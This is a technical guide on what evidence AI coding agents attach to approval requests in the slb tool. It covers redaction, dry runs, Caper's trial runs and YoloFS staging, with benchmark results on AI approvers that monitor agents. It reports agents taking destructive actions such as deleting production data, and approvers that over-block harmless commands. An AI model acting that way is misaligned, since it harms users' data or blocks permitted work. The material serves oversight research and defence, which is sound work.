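An attachment can reveal secrets to everyone who can read the request. Configuration files often contain database passwords, and logs sometimes record the access tokens that programs send to each other. A screenshot can include a customer's address or a private message that popped up in the corner.

This is easy to do by accident in slb because the agent's shell holds the credentials that approved commands use. The README on Ecosyste.ms lists Amazon access keys and database connection details among them. Many are in environment variables, named values that a shell passes to the programs it starts. An agent might attach the output of `env`, which prints all the environment variables, to show which cluster it was using. The reviewer would probably get the access keys too.

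People and agents other than the reviewer may see a request. A project's owner can let people and agents from other projects review requests. slb can also announce requests in a shared message thread for agents, or send them to an outside service such as Slack. The README describes what is sent to these services only as "request details", so an owner should check what that includes before connecting a busy channel. slb keeps a searchable history of past requests, so a password in a request may stay readable long after the command has run.

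When an AI model reads an attachment, the contents usually go to the company that runs the model. If the requester and an AI reviewer use models run by different companies, a password in the attachment reaches both companies.

Redaction means removing or covering the sensitive parts before anyone else sees them. The README doesn't describe any redaction in slb, so the agent or the owner has to arrange it. A program can search text for known patterns, such as the `AKIA` at the start of many Amazon access key IDs, but it can easily miss an ordinary password, which has no recognisable pattern. The program also has to run before slb encodes the file in base64, because afterwards a search for `AKIA` won't find the key. For images, a solid box is safer than blurring, which people can sometimes reverse.

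Redaction can also hide what the reviewer most needs to know. Consider a connection string, which tells a program how to reach a database:

`postgres://app:s3cret@prod-db.example.com/customers`

A cautious redaction program might remove the whole line because it contains a password. The reviewer would then lose the server's name and the database's name, which show that the command would affect production. It is better to hide only the password:

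`postgres://app:****@prod-db.example.com/customers`

A reviewer of the PocketOS deletion wouldn't have needed the characters of the access token, but its name and permissions would have been very useful, since Crane had created it to manage web domains. If a list contains customers' names, the program can replace each name with its own label throughout, such as "customer 1", so the reviewer can see that two records belong to the same person without learning who it is. The program should also mark every place where it has removed something, since a reviewer who doesn't know that a line is missing can't ask about it.

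People disagree about what counts as private, so a fixed list of secrets won't suit everyone. In the study by Mozannar and colleagues, two participants liked the idea of the agent knowing their passwords, two wanted full control over sensitive data, and one wasn't sure about giving the agent even a zip code. They were talking about sharing data with an agent, not a reviewer. Still, a program that removes only passwords and keys would leave the zip code in the attachment.

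If a secret gets into a request, its owner should replace the password or token even if the attachment has been deleted, because someone may already have read or copied it. An agent can often avoid the problem by running a narrower query or command, which also gives the reviewer less to read. To show how much data a table contains, it can attach the result of `count(*)` instead of a sample of the rows. To show which cluster it is using, it can attach the one line from `kubectl config current-context` instead of everything that `env` prints.

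## Showing a command's effects before it is approved

Many of the attachments discussed so far show what exists before a command runs, such as the number of rows in a table, so the reviewer still has to work out what the command will do. Three methods give more direct evidence. A dry run, such as the Terraform plan described earlier, reports what a command would do without doing it. A trial run executes the command in an isolated copy of the workspace (the project's files and the system around them), so any damage happens to the copy. A staging area lets the command run but keeps its changes out of the real files until someone accepts them.

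| Method | Does the command run? | What it shows | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry run | No | What the tool expects to change | `terraform plan -destroy` |
| Trial run | Yes, in a copy | What changed in the copy | Caper |
| Staging area | Yes, with file changes held back | What would change in the real files | YoloFS |

Dry-run output is the easiest to attach because it usually needs only the tool that would run the real command. The other two methods need extra software.

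### What dry runs compute and what they miss

Terraform keeps a state file, which records the servers, databases and other resources it manages. To produce a destroy plan, it reads that file, checks the current condition of each resource with the cloud provider and lists everything it would delete. The plan omits anything that isn't in the state file, such as a reporting server that a colleague set up by hand, even if that server reads from one of the databases and will stop working when the database is deleted. The plan also doesn't test whether the deletions will succeed. Amazon normally blocks the deletion of a storage bucket that still contains files, so `terraform destroy` could remove several servers and then stop with an error.

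`kubectl diff` compares the objects in a Kubernetes cluster with what they would look like after someone applied a given file. If the file reduces a program from five copies to one, the output shows both numbers. This previews `kubectl apply` but not `kubectl delete`. For deletions, the agent can add `--dry-run=server`, which makes the cluster check the request and print the names of the objects without removing them. If the object is a namespace, a section of a cluster that can hold many programs and their data, the dry run prints a single line even though the deletion would remove everything inside. The agent should therefore also attach a listing of the contents. `kubectl get all` gives an incomplete listing because it leaves out several kinds of object, including stored passwords and claims on disk space.

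`make -n` prints the commands that `make` would run. If `make clean` would delete the source code, the output might contain `rm -rf src .git`, which an experienced reviewer would notice. If the Makefile, which defines these commands, instead runs a script that deletes the code, the output contains only the script's name.

A Git preview also has to match the command under review. slb has an optional dry-run setting, and the README on Ecosyste.ms lists `git diff` as one of three supported previews. Without arguments, `git diff` omits staged changes (edits marked for the next commit), which `git reset --hard` also discards. `git diff HEAD` shows both staged and unstaged changes. Neither diff command lists untracked files, which `git clean -fd` deletes, so the right preview for that command is `git clean -nd`.

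The other two previews in slb's list are `terraform plan` and `kubectl diff`, which stand in for `apply` commands. The documented list has no preview for `terraform destroy` or `kubectl delete`. The README also doesn't make clear whether slb shows the output to the reviewer or only checks it just before running an approved command, so an agent should attach any dry run the reviewer is meant to see. `rm -rf` has no dry-run mode, and the closest equivalent is a list of the files in the folder.

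Some commands have a dry-run flag that previews very little. Elastic's reference page *stack kb streams get-streams-streamname-attachments cli command* covers a command that fetches the attachments on a data stream. It describes the `--dry-run` flag as validating all inputs and exiting, with "preview changes" in brackets, though the command only reads data and has no changes to preview. If a deletion command's flag worked the same way, "dry run succeeded" would mean only that the agent had filled in the options correctly. A reviewer who took it to mean that the deletion was safe would be worse off than one with no attachment.

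A tool can also make the preview the default. Arcjet's *Designing a CLI for AI agents* describes a command-line tool in which any command that would change something first returns a list of the changes and the exact command to confirm them. The agent is supposed to show the user the list and, if the user agrees, run the confirming command, which ends in `--confirm`. Arcjet avoided an ordinary "are you sure?" prompt because it is awkward for an agent to answer one while a program is running.

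This makes the preview harder to forget, but the example in Arcjet's post only repeats what is already in the command: the rule to be updated, the new mode, the new maximum of 100 requests and the new 60-second window. A reviewer would also want the old settings and an estimate of how many visitors the new limit would turn away. The design depends on the agent waiting for the user, since the agent receives the confirming command along with the list.

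### When gathering evidence does the damage

Producing an attachment is itself an action, and one small mistake can turn a preview into the real thing. PostgreSQL has a command called `EXPLAIN` that shows how the database would carry out a query. Compare these two lines:

`EXPLAIN DELETE FROM users WHERE last_login < '2020-01-01'`

`EXPLAIN ANALYZE DELETE FROM users WHERE last_login < '2020-01-01'`

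In PostgreSQL, `EXPLAIN DELETE` prints a plan with an estimate of how many rows match and deletes nothing, but `EXPLAIN ANALYZE DELETE` carries out the deletion to measure how long each step takes. An agent that adds `ANALYZE` to give its reviewer better numbers might therefore delete the rows before the reviewer has approved the deletion.

A programmer can run the second line safely inside a transaction, which is a group of database changes that take effect together or not at all, and then cancel the transaction with `ROLLBACK`. This also works for `DROP TABLE` in PostgreSQL. It is still risky on a busy production database, because other programs may have to wait for the table until the rollback. If the reviewer only needs to know how many rows would be deleted, `SELECT count(*)` with the same condition gives an exact number without changing them. But neither that count nor a plain `EXPLAIN`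 shows whether deleting a user would also delete the user's orders. That depends on the rules that link the tables, so the agent should attach those rules as well.

Other previews can run code too. `make -n` still executes any commands the Makefile uses to set its variables, along with any lines its author has marked to run even in a preview. `terraform plan` can start an outside program if the project's configuration tells it to fetch data that way. This rarely matters in a project the user wrote, but if the agent has just downloaded the project, the preview could do the harm the reviewer was supposed to prevent.

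slb's `--attach-cmd` raises the same problem. The README calls these "context-gathering commands", but it's unclear from the README whether slb assigns them a risk tier or holds dangerous ones for approval. If it doesn't, an agent could wipe a database while preparing a request about something else.

The Claude Code hook may not help either. It has to let through `slb request "DROP TABLE users"`, or no agent could file that request, so it can't block every line that contains a dangerous command. It may therefore also let through whatever comes after `--attach-cmd`. Applying slb's ordinary patterns to the attached command would be an improvement, but they might well block the harmless `EXPLAIN` line above along with the harmful one, because both contain the same `DELETE` with a condition, which slb puts in the dangerous tier.

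An owner can test whether slb holds attached commands until approval by creating a `scratch` folder in a throwaway project and filing a request with `--attach-cmd "rm -rf ./scratch"`. If the folder disappears before anyone approves the request, slb doesn't hold them. Having agents gather evidence through an account that can read data but not change it is a more dependable protection. If an agent then uses `ANALYZE` on a deletion by mistake, it gets a permission error, which is good evidence for the reviewer.

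### How Caper tries a command out

A trial run avoids the main weakness of a dry run, because it shows what a command did instead of what a tool expected it to do. *Shall We Approve?*, which supplied the AI reviewer's checklist mentioned earlier, presents a system called Caper that gives every shell command a trial run before deciding whether to keep the results. It works inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs:

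1. The agent proposes a command, and Caper saves a snapshot of the container.
2. Caper runs the command in the container with the network off and a time limit. Meanwhile, a program called `strace` records what the command asks the operating system to do, such as opening files, starting other programs or connecting to a server. Caper keeps the command's output from the agent for now.
3. Caper condenses this record into an effects report, a short account of what the command did. It lists lasting changes to files, attempted connections and printed text, and names the program responsible for each. For small text files, it includes the lines that changed. It also notes when a program read a file that holds passwords or keys, even if the program did nothing further with them.
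4. An AI model acting as the approver reads the user's task, the conversation so far, the command and the effects report. It allows or blocks the command and gives a short reason.
5. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the container as the command left it and passes the output to the agent. If the approver blocks it, Caper restores the snapshot and passes on the reason, with an instruction to find a safer approach instead of repeating the same operation in another form.

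Caper runs an allowed command only once, so nothing can change between the preview and the real run, but the agent has to wait for the decision. With an AI approver, the median decision took 3.2 seconds, and the snapshot and other steps added about half a second for an allowed command or 1.5 seconds for a blocked one. A person would take longer, and the agent couldn't do anything else in that container in the meantime.

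In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a project, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. The Makefile's `clean` step deletes only the `build` folder in one workspace, but in another it deletes `src`, which holds the source code, and `.git`, which holds the project's history. The request and command are the same in both, but the effects report from the trial run would list different deletions. Anyone comparing those deletions with the request could tell in which workspace to block the command.

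`make -n` might have revealed what this Makefile would do, but it can't do this for a compiled program. In one test, a user asked an agent to deploy a project by running `./tool`, which also replaced the contents of a source file with the comment "// removed". The effects report showed the old line and the new one. Caper blocked the command, and the agent then copied the files to the deployment folder itself.

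In another test, the agent ran a script called `check-deps.py`, whose name suggests that it checks the other software a project relies on. The script read `.env`, a file that often contains passwords, and then tried to connect to outside addresses. It made no lasting change to any file, so a reviewer who saw only a list of changed files would have found nothing wrong.

The effects report can also hint at a problem without fully explaining it. In a third test, `make migrate` was supposed to update a database but also dropped three tables. The report couldn't show which tables were gone, only that the database file had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB. The approver blocked the command because the smaller file suggested data loss and there was no backup. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script. This was partly luck, because the tool had also run `VACUUM`, which compacts a database.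 Without that step, some databases leave the file the same size after dropping a table, and the report would have shown no sign of the loss. For databases, counts of tables and rows before and after the trial run would be better evidence than file size.

### The test with harmless twins

To test whether the effects report improves decisions, the researchers built 102 dangerous tasks from 13 small projects. In each task, they asked an agent to do something ordinary, such as build a project, by running a supplied tool. The tool did the job but also deleted or overwrote a file not mentioned in the request. The researchers packaged the harmful code in four ways: a readable script, a Makefile that calls a script, a chain of scripts, and a compiled program with its source code removed.

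Each dangerous task also had a harmless twin, with the same request and command but no hidden damage in the tool. Without the twins, an approver could score perfectly by blocking everything. Blocking the tool in a twin is always a false block.

The same AI agent attempted the tasks once with each system. In the table, a harmful outcome means the protected file was missing or had lost its original content at the end.

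| System | What it does | Harmful outcomes | Twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | Runs every command | 71.6% | – |
| CARE | Checks commands against rules, with an AI judge for unclear cases | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | AI model reads the request, history and command | 94.1% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | AI model reads the request and command | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | AI model reads the request and command | 67.6% | 0.0% |
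| Claude Code auto mode | Rules and an AI model that reads the conversation | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | Shows the agent its file changes | 35.3% | – |
| Caper | AI model also reads the effects report | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The approvers that read only text could barely tell a dangerous task from its harmless twin. For example, gpt-oss-safeguard blocked the harmful command in 14.7% of the dangerous tasks and the harmless one in 15.7% of the twins. Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and the harmless one in 1.0% of the twins. The agent finished 60.8% of the dangerous tasks without harm with Caper, compared with at most 22.5% with any of the other six systems.

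TS-Guard's 94.1% is strange because the agent did less damage when no approval was required. TS-Guard blocked 39% of the commands it checked but rarely blocked the harmful one, so it may have stopped the agent from inspecting the tools before running them. If so, that is a reason not to make agents ask permission just to inspect something.

This test suits Caper very well because Caper's developers designed the tasks, and all the harm is file damage within the container, hidden inside tools. The result was less dramatic on SABER, an existing benchmark with a wider range of harm. Harmful outcomes fell from 19.7% with no approval to 6.7% with Caper, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for the other six systems. The researchers had corrected SABER's scoring after finding false alarms, but Caper also did best under the original scoring, with 9.0% against 16.0% for auto mode, the next best.

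The SABER results are weaker for the kinds of harm that matter most here. For data destruction, Caper allowed harm in 14.3% of tasks and auto mode in 13.0%. For file system damage, Caper allowed harm in 10.6% and CARE in 8.5%. Each gap appears to be a single task, which is too small to show that Caper is worse, but the results suggest that its overall lead comes mostly from other harms, such as code tampering and leaked information.

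### Observed effects, predicted effects and more context

The researchers then repeated the test with the 102 pairs, varying what Caper's approver could read. This is the most useful part of the study for deciding what to attach to a request.

| What the approver read | Harmful outcomes | Twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Command and full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Command, full dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
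| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Command, full dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| The same, without the changed lines | 13.7% | 2.9% |

More context reduced harm, but mostly because it made the approver more likely to block commands in general. With the full dialogue, the approver blocked more than three in five of the harmless twins. When it read only the command, it seems to have judged by the command's name, blocking every harmless twin that ran `./run.sh` or `./tool` but only a few of those that ran `make go`.

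Another AI model produced the predicted effects by reading the command and the files it referred to, then writing down what it expected to happen. Harm fell to 3.9%, slightly below the rate with observed effects, but false blocks stayed at 61.8%. The predicting model couldn't read compiled programs, and the approver blocked every harmless twin that used one. The "expected effect" in an slb request is also a prediction. On this evidence, even a careful prediction from a separate model doesn't give the approver enough information to let most harmless commands through.

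Showing the approver a command's observed effects reduced both harm and false blocks. The approver did best with only the command and the effects report, at 1.0% harm and no false blocks. Adding the dialogue raised harm to 7.8%, an increase from one task to eight. The dialogue may have given the approver reasons to excuse what it saw, though the test doesn't establish that.

Reviewers should still consider the user's request. In all 102 dangerous tasks, the harm was to a file the user hadn't mentioned, so an approver could do well by blocking any unexpected damage to a source file. But real users sometimes ask an agent to delete source files. The effects report may then look the same for a correct deletion and a terrible mistake, and the approver can tell them apart only by reading the request.

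The last row of the table shows that when the report left out the changed lines, harmful outcomes rose from three to ten among the tasks in which the tool overwrote a file. Harmful outcomes from deletions did not change, because the report still listed the missing file. A list of changed files is therefore enough to show a deletion, but for an overwritten file the agent should attach the old and new contents.

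The approver also has to be able to interpret the evidence. When the researchers used a weaker AI model as the approver, showing it observed effects cut its false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. That increase could be due to chance, but the weaker model did not get better at catching harm, even though the reports contained the information it needed.

All of these approvers were AI models, so we can't infer from the percentages how well people would do or whether they would make good use of an effects report. A person may start skimming by the third report, while an AI model can read ten per task without getting bored. But a person who saw only the request and the command couldn't tell the dangerous task from its twin either, because both tasks in each pair have the same request and command.

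### Holding changes back with YoloFS

Caper requires a decision after every command. YoloFS, the filesystem that Zhong and colleagues built in response to the reports of damaged files, lets the agent keep working and leaves the main review until later. The agent sees its changes as if they had already been applied, but they reach the user's original files only when the user accepts them.

YoloFS also saves a snapshot after each command, so the agent can see what the command changed and go back if something looks wrong. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the agent thought the changes were part of the job, but YoloFS still held them back, so the user could have rejected them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time with or without YoloFS, but needed the user less often with it.

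The 35.3% harm rate for YoloFS in the Caper study looks much worse, but it measures the files as the agent left them, before the point where a user in real use could have rejected the changes. The agent could usually repair the damage when it acted. It undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and only three of those ended in harm. In the other 36, it undid nothing, and 33 ended in harm. The study also used a recreation of the part of YoloFS that the agent sees instead of the filesystem itself.

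With staging, the reviewer decides whether to keep a set of changes instead of whether to run a command. That decision is easier to base on evidence because the changes already exist and the reviewer can inspect them. Staging also interrupts the reviewer less often. But a session can include hundreds of commands, and one deleted file is easier to miss among 200 changed files than in a report about a single command. Rejecting an early mistake may also mean redoing later work that depends on it. An agent using slb could approximate staging on a small scale by making its changes in a separate copy of the project and attaching a comparison with the original.

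### Effects that a local rollback can't undo

Caper and YoloFS can restore files because they control the place where the files are stored, but they can't undo an email, a bank transfer or the disclosure of a password. Zhong and colleagues give the example of running `cargo build`, an ordinary command for compiling a program, in a project that includes malicious code. The build reads the user's SSH key, which gives access to other computers, and changes the user's shell settings. A staging area can hold back the changed settings, but if the build has already sent the key to an attacker, discarding the file changes doesn't undo that. YoloFS therefore also has rules that can stop a program from reading sensitive files, and the user can adjust these rules while the agent works.

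On SABER, which includes this kind of leak, 21.2% of tasks ended in harm with YoloFS, compared with 19.7% without any approval. *Shall We Approve?* attributes YoloFS's result to stolen credentials that nobody can take back. The difference is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that undoing file changes reduced this kind of harm.

Caper deals with the problem by turning off the network during the trial run. The effects report then shows that a program tried to connect, where to, and which files it had read beforehand. This is good protection against leaks, but it makes Caper much less informative about commands meant to change a remote system. If an agent tried `terraform destroy` this way, the reviewer would learn that the command had tried and failed to reach the cloud provider, but wouldn't get the list of 14 resources that a plain dry run provides. In the PocketOS case, a trial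 run would have shown an attempt to contact Railway, but not what was on the volume.

One proposal is to send the command's network traffic to a recording proxy, a program that stores each request and returns a made-up answer. The reviewer could then read exactly what the command tried to send. This would be very helpful for an email, where the recipients and text are most of what matters. It would help less with a deletion, because the effect depends on what the other system holds, which a made-up answer can't show. A command may also behave differently after a made-up answer than after a real one.

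For cloud resources, the best available evidence is usually a dry run that queries the real service and a lookup of anything the command identifies only by an ID. Before deleting data from a database, a team can restore the latest backup to a separate test server, run the deletion there and attach the row counts from before and after. This takes much longer than a dry run, and the backup may be a day old, but it shows which other tables the deletion affects and proves that the team can restore the backup.

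## How size and runtime limits on attachments are set

The best evidence about a cloud deletion is often long and slow to produce, so an approval tool's limits can determine whether the reviewer sees it. slb's README, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Dicklesworthstone/slb* (2025), gives default values for four limits, which an owner can change in the project's configuration file.

| Setting | Default | What it probably protects |
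|---|---|---|
| `max_file_size` | 1,048,576 bytes (1 MiB) | Storage and transfer |
| `max_output_size` | 102,400 bytes (100 KiB) | Storage and an AI reviewer's input length |
| `max_command_runtime` | 10 seconds | The agent's waiting time |
| `max_image_dimension` | 4,096 pixels | Memory |

A KiB is 1,024 bytes, and a MiB is 1,024 KiB. The last column is inference, because the README doesn't explain the limits. ACFS Academy describes three AI models' comments on the plan for slb before agents wrote the code, but doesn't mention attachment limits. The release notes in *github Dicklesworthstone/slb v0.1.0* list tests for attachments but don't explain the limits either. All four values are the kind of round numbers programmers often pick out of habit, so they may not be based on measurements of real attachments.

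### What each limit protects

Base64 turns every three bytes into four characters, so a file of the maximum size becomes 1,398,104 bytes when slb encodes it. MailLaser's *Attachments*, the documentation for a program that forwards email attachments, notes that this extra third counts against the program's message size limit. The README doesn't specify whether slb measures files before or after encoding. If it measures them after, the largest file an agent can attach is 786,432 bytes.

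Disk space alone hardly explains such a low limit, since slb can save up to 100 MB of data to undo a single command. ServiceNow's *Maximum allowed attachment size* (2026) recommends a limit of 1,024 MB or less on its business platform, because larger files could fill the storage and make the service unavailable. slb's limit is about a thousand times lower. However, the README mentions no limit on the number of attachments, so 50 files of 1 MiB each might still get through. A software library documented on pkg.go.dev sets a separate limit on the number of attachments per message.

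Images need their own limit because a program has to decompress an image to display it. At four bytes per pixel, an image of 4,096 by 4,096 pixels takes up 64 MiB of memory. A blank image of 16,384 by 16,384 pixels takes up 1 GiB, even though its file can be much smaller than 1 MiB.

This limit also affects ordinary screenshots. A full-screen capture from a 4K display fits at 3,840 pixels wide, but one from a 5K display is too wide at 5,120. The agent should usually crop an oversized image to the relevant window instead of shrinking it. Shrinking a 20,000-pixel capture of a long web page to 4,096 pixels reduces the text to about a fifth of its original size, which is probably too small to read.

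The 100 KiB limit that slb sets on command output does little to keep attachments short enough to review. That much text is about 1,280 lines of 80 characters. At six characters per word and 250 words per minute, it would take 68 minutes to read as prose, and slb's sample configuration escalates an unanswered request after 30 minutes. People search and skim command output instead of reading every word, but output within the limit can still be far too long for a reviewer.

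An AI reviewer reads faster than a person, but it can take in only a limited number of tokens, or word fragments. At roughly four bytes per token, 100 KiB of output is about 25,600 tokens and a 1 MiB text file is about 262,000, which is more than some models accept. A limit on what the model reads can also cause it to miss a harmful effect. In Caper's tests, the model that predicted a command's effects read at most 16 files and 32 KB, so it could have missed a deletion in the seventeenth file.

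### Caper's budget for its approver

Caper limits the size of its effects report to suit the reader. The target is 4 KiB and the maximum is 8 KiB, which is about 50 to 100 lines of 80 characters, or roughly three to five and a half minutes of prose reading. In the test with the dependency-checking script, Caper reduced a 165 KB record of the script's requests to the operating system to a 3.4 KB report.

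Most of that reduction comes from leaving out routine events, such as a program loading its standard libraries. Caper also merges repeated events. The script tried 16 times to connect to each of three addresses, and the report covers all 48 attempts in one entry.

If the report is still over 4 KiB, *Shall We Approve?* describes three further steps. Suppose a command reads 300 files in `src` and 40 in `config`, then changes some other files:

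1. Caper groups the files that the command read by folder, so 340 names become two entries.
2. It replaces those entries with a count, such as "340 files read".
3. Only then does it summarise the files that the command changed.

This order makes sense because an approver usually needs to know what a command changed more than what it read. The main exception is files that hold passwords or keys, which Caper reports separately.

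However much Caper has to cut, the report always shows whether the command finished, timed out or stopped for another reason, and how many events of each kind Caper observed, included and left out. Without those counts, a command that did too much to list could look the same in a short report as one that did very little. An approver who sees "12 file changes shown, 4,988 omitted" at least knows that most of the evidence is missing.

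The counts can't show whether any of the 4,988 files was important. There is also little evidence on how well approvers cope with a shortened report, because few commands in *Shall We Approve?* produced one. On SABER, the median report was 0.9 KB, and 95% were no larger than 2.6 KB. These results don't show that 4 KiB is the right length for a person.

### Why chat assistants have such different limits

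Published attachment limits for AI assistants vary widely. Microsoft's *File attachments in Azure SRE Agent* gives a limit of five files per message, with up to 10 MB each and 50 MB in total. Red Hat's *The c command warns about the size of an attachment* gives a limit of 2 KB for the company's command-line assistant, or 32 KB from version 10.1 of its operating system. Both limits apply to material a person sends to an assistant, so they aren't recommendations for approval requests.

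The difference probably depends on how each tool uses the text. Azure's agent saves text files in a workspace and opens them with file tools, so it can search a 10 MB log for the relevant part. Red Hat's limit covers the question and its context together, which suggests that the assistant sends the whole text to the model. An approval tool can likewise store a large file for the reviewer to search, but anything the reviewer needs to read in full should be short.

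In a sample warning in Red Hat's documentation, the assistant trims a question and its attached material from 478.46 KB to 2 KB, about 0.4% of the original. The person who attached the file sees the warning and can send a better extract. If an approval tool trimmed attachments this way, the warning might reach only the agent that filed the request, so the tool should store the warning with the attachment for the reviewer to see.

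The order of attachments can matter too. Roomote, an AI coding assistant, reads large attachments in the order the user added them, and they share one text budget, according to its documentation. A very large early file can leave later files with only their names included. In a tool that worked this way, an agent that attached a long error log first could prevent the inclusion of a one-line result showing that the target was a production database.

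### What to do with output that is too long

The README doesn't specify whether slb rejects or truncates oversized attachments. Rejecting is usually better for files and images, since half an image file may not open and half a configuration file can be misleading, but the choice is harder for command output.

Suppose `terraform plan -destroy` prints 3,000 lines about 150 resources, and the only database is on line 2,400. At 50 bytes per line, the plan is 150,000 bytes, well over slb's limit for command output. The reviewer's chance of noticing the database depends on what the tool does next:

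| Method | What the reviewer gets | Does it include the database? |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the output | Nothing, unless the agent tries again | No |
| Keep the first 100 KiB | Lines 1 to 2,048 | No |
| Keep the last 100 KiB | Lines 953 to 3,000 | Yes, by luck |
| Keep 1 KiB from the start and 512 bytes from the end | About 30 lines | No |
| Have an AI model summarise it | A paragraph or two | Only if the model mentions it |
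| List one line per resource | About 150 lines | Yes |
| Give a short summary and the full plan | A few lines, with the rest available | Yes |

Rejecting the plan avoids misleading the reviewer, and with a good error message the agent would know to produce something shorter. But the agent might file the request again without the plan. Keeping only the start loses both the database and the total at the end of the plan. Keeping only the end happens to work here, but it would fail if the database were on line 900.

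The small start-and-end sample in the fourth row uses the default sizes in docs.rs' *output limit.rs*, source code that limits what a tool returns to an AI model. That sample might be enough for a program that prints its settings first and its result last, but it is a poor way to shorten a list in which any line could be the important one.

Size limits can also easily cut off error messages. The command tool in docs.rs' *agent-sdk 0.9.2* puts a command's error output after its normal output, then shortens the combined text to 30,000 bytes. If it keeps the start of that text, a command that prints a lot and then fails could look as if it had succeeded.

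However a tool shortens an attachment, it should mark the cut. rtk-ai's *passthrough_max_chars truncates output silently (no marker)* (2026), a user's bug report, describes a tool that cut output at 2,000 characters without notice. An agent asked for the history of a branch with 252 commits (saved changes) and got only about 50 lines, which misled it about how much work the branch contained. A reviewer could be misled in the same way by a shortened list of files to be deleted.

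The tool should keep the full text somewhere, because a marker showing that text was cut doesn't bring it back. In the GitHub thread *Allow customising number of lines shown before &lt;n lines omitted&gt;*, a programmer complains that shortened output keeps hiding the key details of failed automated tests. Code on GitCode for an agent tool called oh-my-pi records how many lines and bytes the command produced, how many the tool kept and how many it dropped from the middle, along with an ID for opening the complete output.

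For the destroy plan, the agent could make a list with one line per resource by running this command:

`terraform plan -destroy -no-color | grep -E "will be destroyed|^Plan:"`

The result is about 7,500 bytes. It also includes Terraform's own total, so if the total is 150, the reviewer can check that the list has 150 entries. If the total is missing, the plan probably failed. Without the total, a reviewer might take an empty list from a failed plan to mean that nothing would be destroyed.

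Using a fixed rule to make the list is better than having an AI write a summary, because the AI might leave out the database as unimportant. The list does omit details such as `skip_final_snapshot`, so the agent should add the plan's full entry for the database. It can also save the complete plan to a text file and attach that with `--attach`, since 150,000 bytes is too much for command output but well within slb's limit for files. The reviewer can then read the list and search the file if something looks odd.

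### Is ten seconds enough?

A ten-second limit is plenty for most local commands. In Caper's tests, the median command ran for 81 milliseconds, and 95% finished within 832 milliseconds. But those commands ran in a container with no network, while a Terraform plan has to query the cloud provider about each resource.

By default, Terraform handles up to ten resources at a time. If each check takes, say, half a second, 150 resources take about 7.5 seconds and 1,000 take about 50, plus Terraform's startup time. A slow provider could take much longer. Even the 150-resource plan might not finish within slb's limit, and the 1,000-resource plan almost certainly wouldn't.

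The README doesn't cover what slb does with partial output when a command times out. How much harm partial output does depends on the command. `du -sh`, which measures the size of a folder, prints nothing until it has finished. Terraform prints a line for each resource it checks before it prints the plan, so the reviewer might get a list of names with no sign of which resources would be deleted. `find` prints file names as it goes, so if a folder holds 900,000 files, a partial list of 40,000 looks like a complete one. Timed-out attachments therefore need a clear label so that reviewers don't treat them as complete.

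An owner can test slb with two harmless commands. `seq 1 30000` prints the numbers from 1 to 30,000, which comes to about 169,000 bytes. If the agent attaches this with `--attach-cmd` and the stored text ends near 18,900, slb has kept the start. If it begins near 12,900, slb has kept the end. For the time limit, the agent can attach the output of this command:

`sh -c 'echo started; sleep 15; echo finished'`

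If the attachment contains only "started", slb keeps partial output. The owner should also check whether anything shows the reviewer that the command timed out.

A longer runtime limit mostly means the agent may wait longer, which matters little when a person may take several minutes to answer anyway. Crush, a coding agent, gives ordinary commands one minute by default and allows up to ten, according to source code on git.secluded.site. A two-minute limit would still stop a stuck command from holding up the agent indefinitely, which is the main reason for setting a short limit.

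Evidence commands can also disrupt other people's work. A slow count on a busy database uses capacity that customers need, and Terraform usually locks its state file while it makes a plan, so colleagues can't change the same resources. A short runtime limit isn't always safer, because killing Terraform abruptly may leave the lock in place and block the next person until someone removes it.

The agent can sometimes avoid the problem by doing the slow work before it files the request. It can save the plan with `terraform plan -destroy -out=destroy.tfplan`, then attach the output of `terraform show -no-color destroy.tfplan`, which doesn't have to query every resource again. Adding `-refresh=false` to the plan command makes it faster by skipping the check of what currently exists, but this is a bad choice before a deletion because the reviewer would see only what Terraform last recorded.

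A saved plan also lets the agent request approval for `terraform apply destroy.tfplan`, which carries out that plan, whereas `terraform destroy` makes a new one. But slb's default patterns don't include `terraform apply`, so the owner should add a pattern for it first, or the command might run without review.

### How to choose limits for a project

The right limits depend on which commands a project's agents want to run and who reviews them. An owner can work them out in six steps:

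1. List the destructive commands that agents request most often. For each one, write down the fact most likely to change the decision and the shortest command that shows it. For `DROP TABLE`, the one-row query described earlier would do.

2. Decide how long a reviewer should spend on the evidence. In the earlier example of a check that flags harmful commands, two minutes of reading would leave most of the 7.3 minutes saved. At 250 words per minute, two minutes is about 3,000 characters, or 40 lines.

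3. Put that reading budget in the agent's instructions, since slb has no setting for it. The owner could ask for a first attachment of no more than 40 lines, with any longer material in a separate file. If a list of 150 resources is too long, the agent can count them by type and name only the databases and storage disks individually.

4. Measure real output. The owner can run each evidence command on the largest projects at a busy time of day and record its size and duration. A test project with six resources would give a misleadingly low figure.

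5. Set the machine limits comfortably above those measurements. Suppose the owner measures 20 destroy plans, and the largest is 260 KB and the slowest takes 70 seconds. Limits of 400 KiB and two minutes would fit all of them:

```toml
[attachments]
max_output_size = 409600
max_command_runtime = 120
```

6. Test what happens just above each limit, and check how the attachment looks to the reviewer. The owner should repeat the measurements when the project has grown or when agents start to report that attachments don't fit.

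The third step matters most when the reader is a person. If an owner only raises slb's output limit to fit the 3,000-line plan, the reviewer can see the database on line 2,400 but can't find it any more easily. An AI reviewer may cope with more text. *20k command result limit is far too little*, by a user of the code editor Cursor, argues that an agent should get as much command output as its remaining input length allows. That is reasonable for comparing large sets of code changes, but Caper's approver did better with a short report than with the full dialogue added, so filling the available space isn't a good default for approvals.

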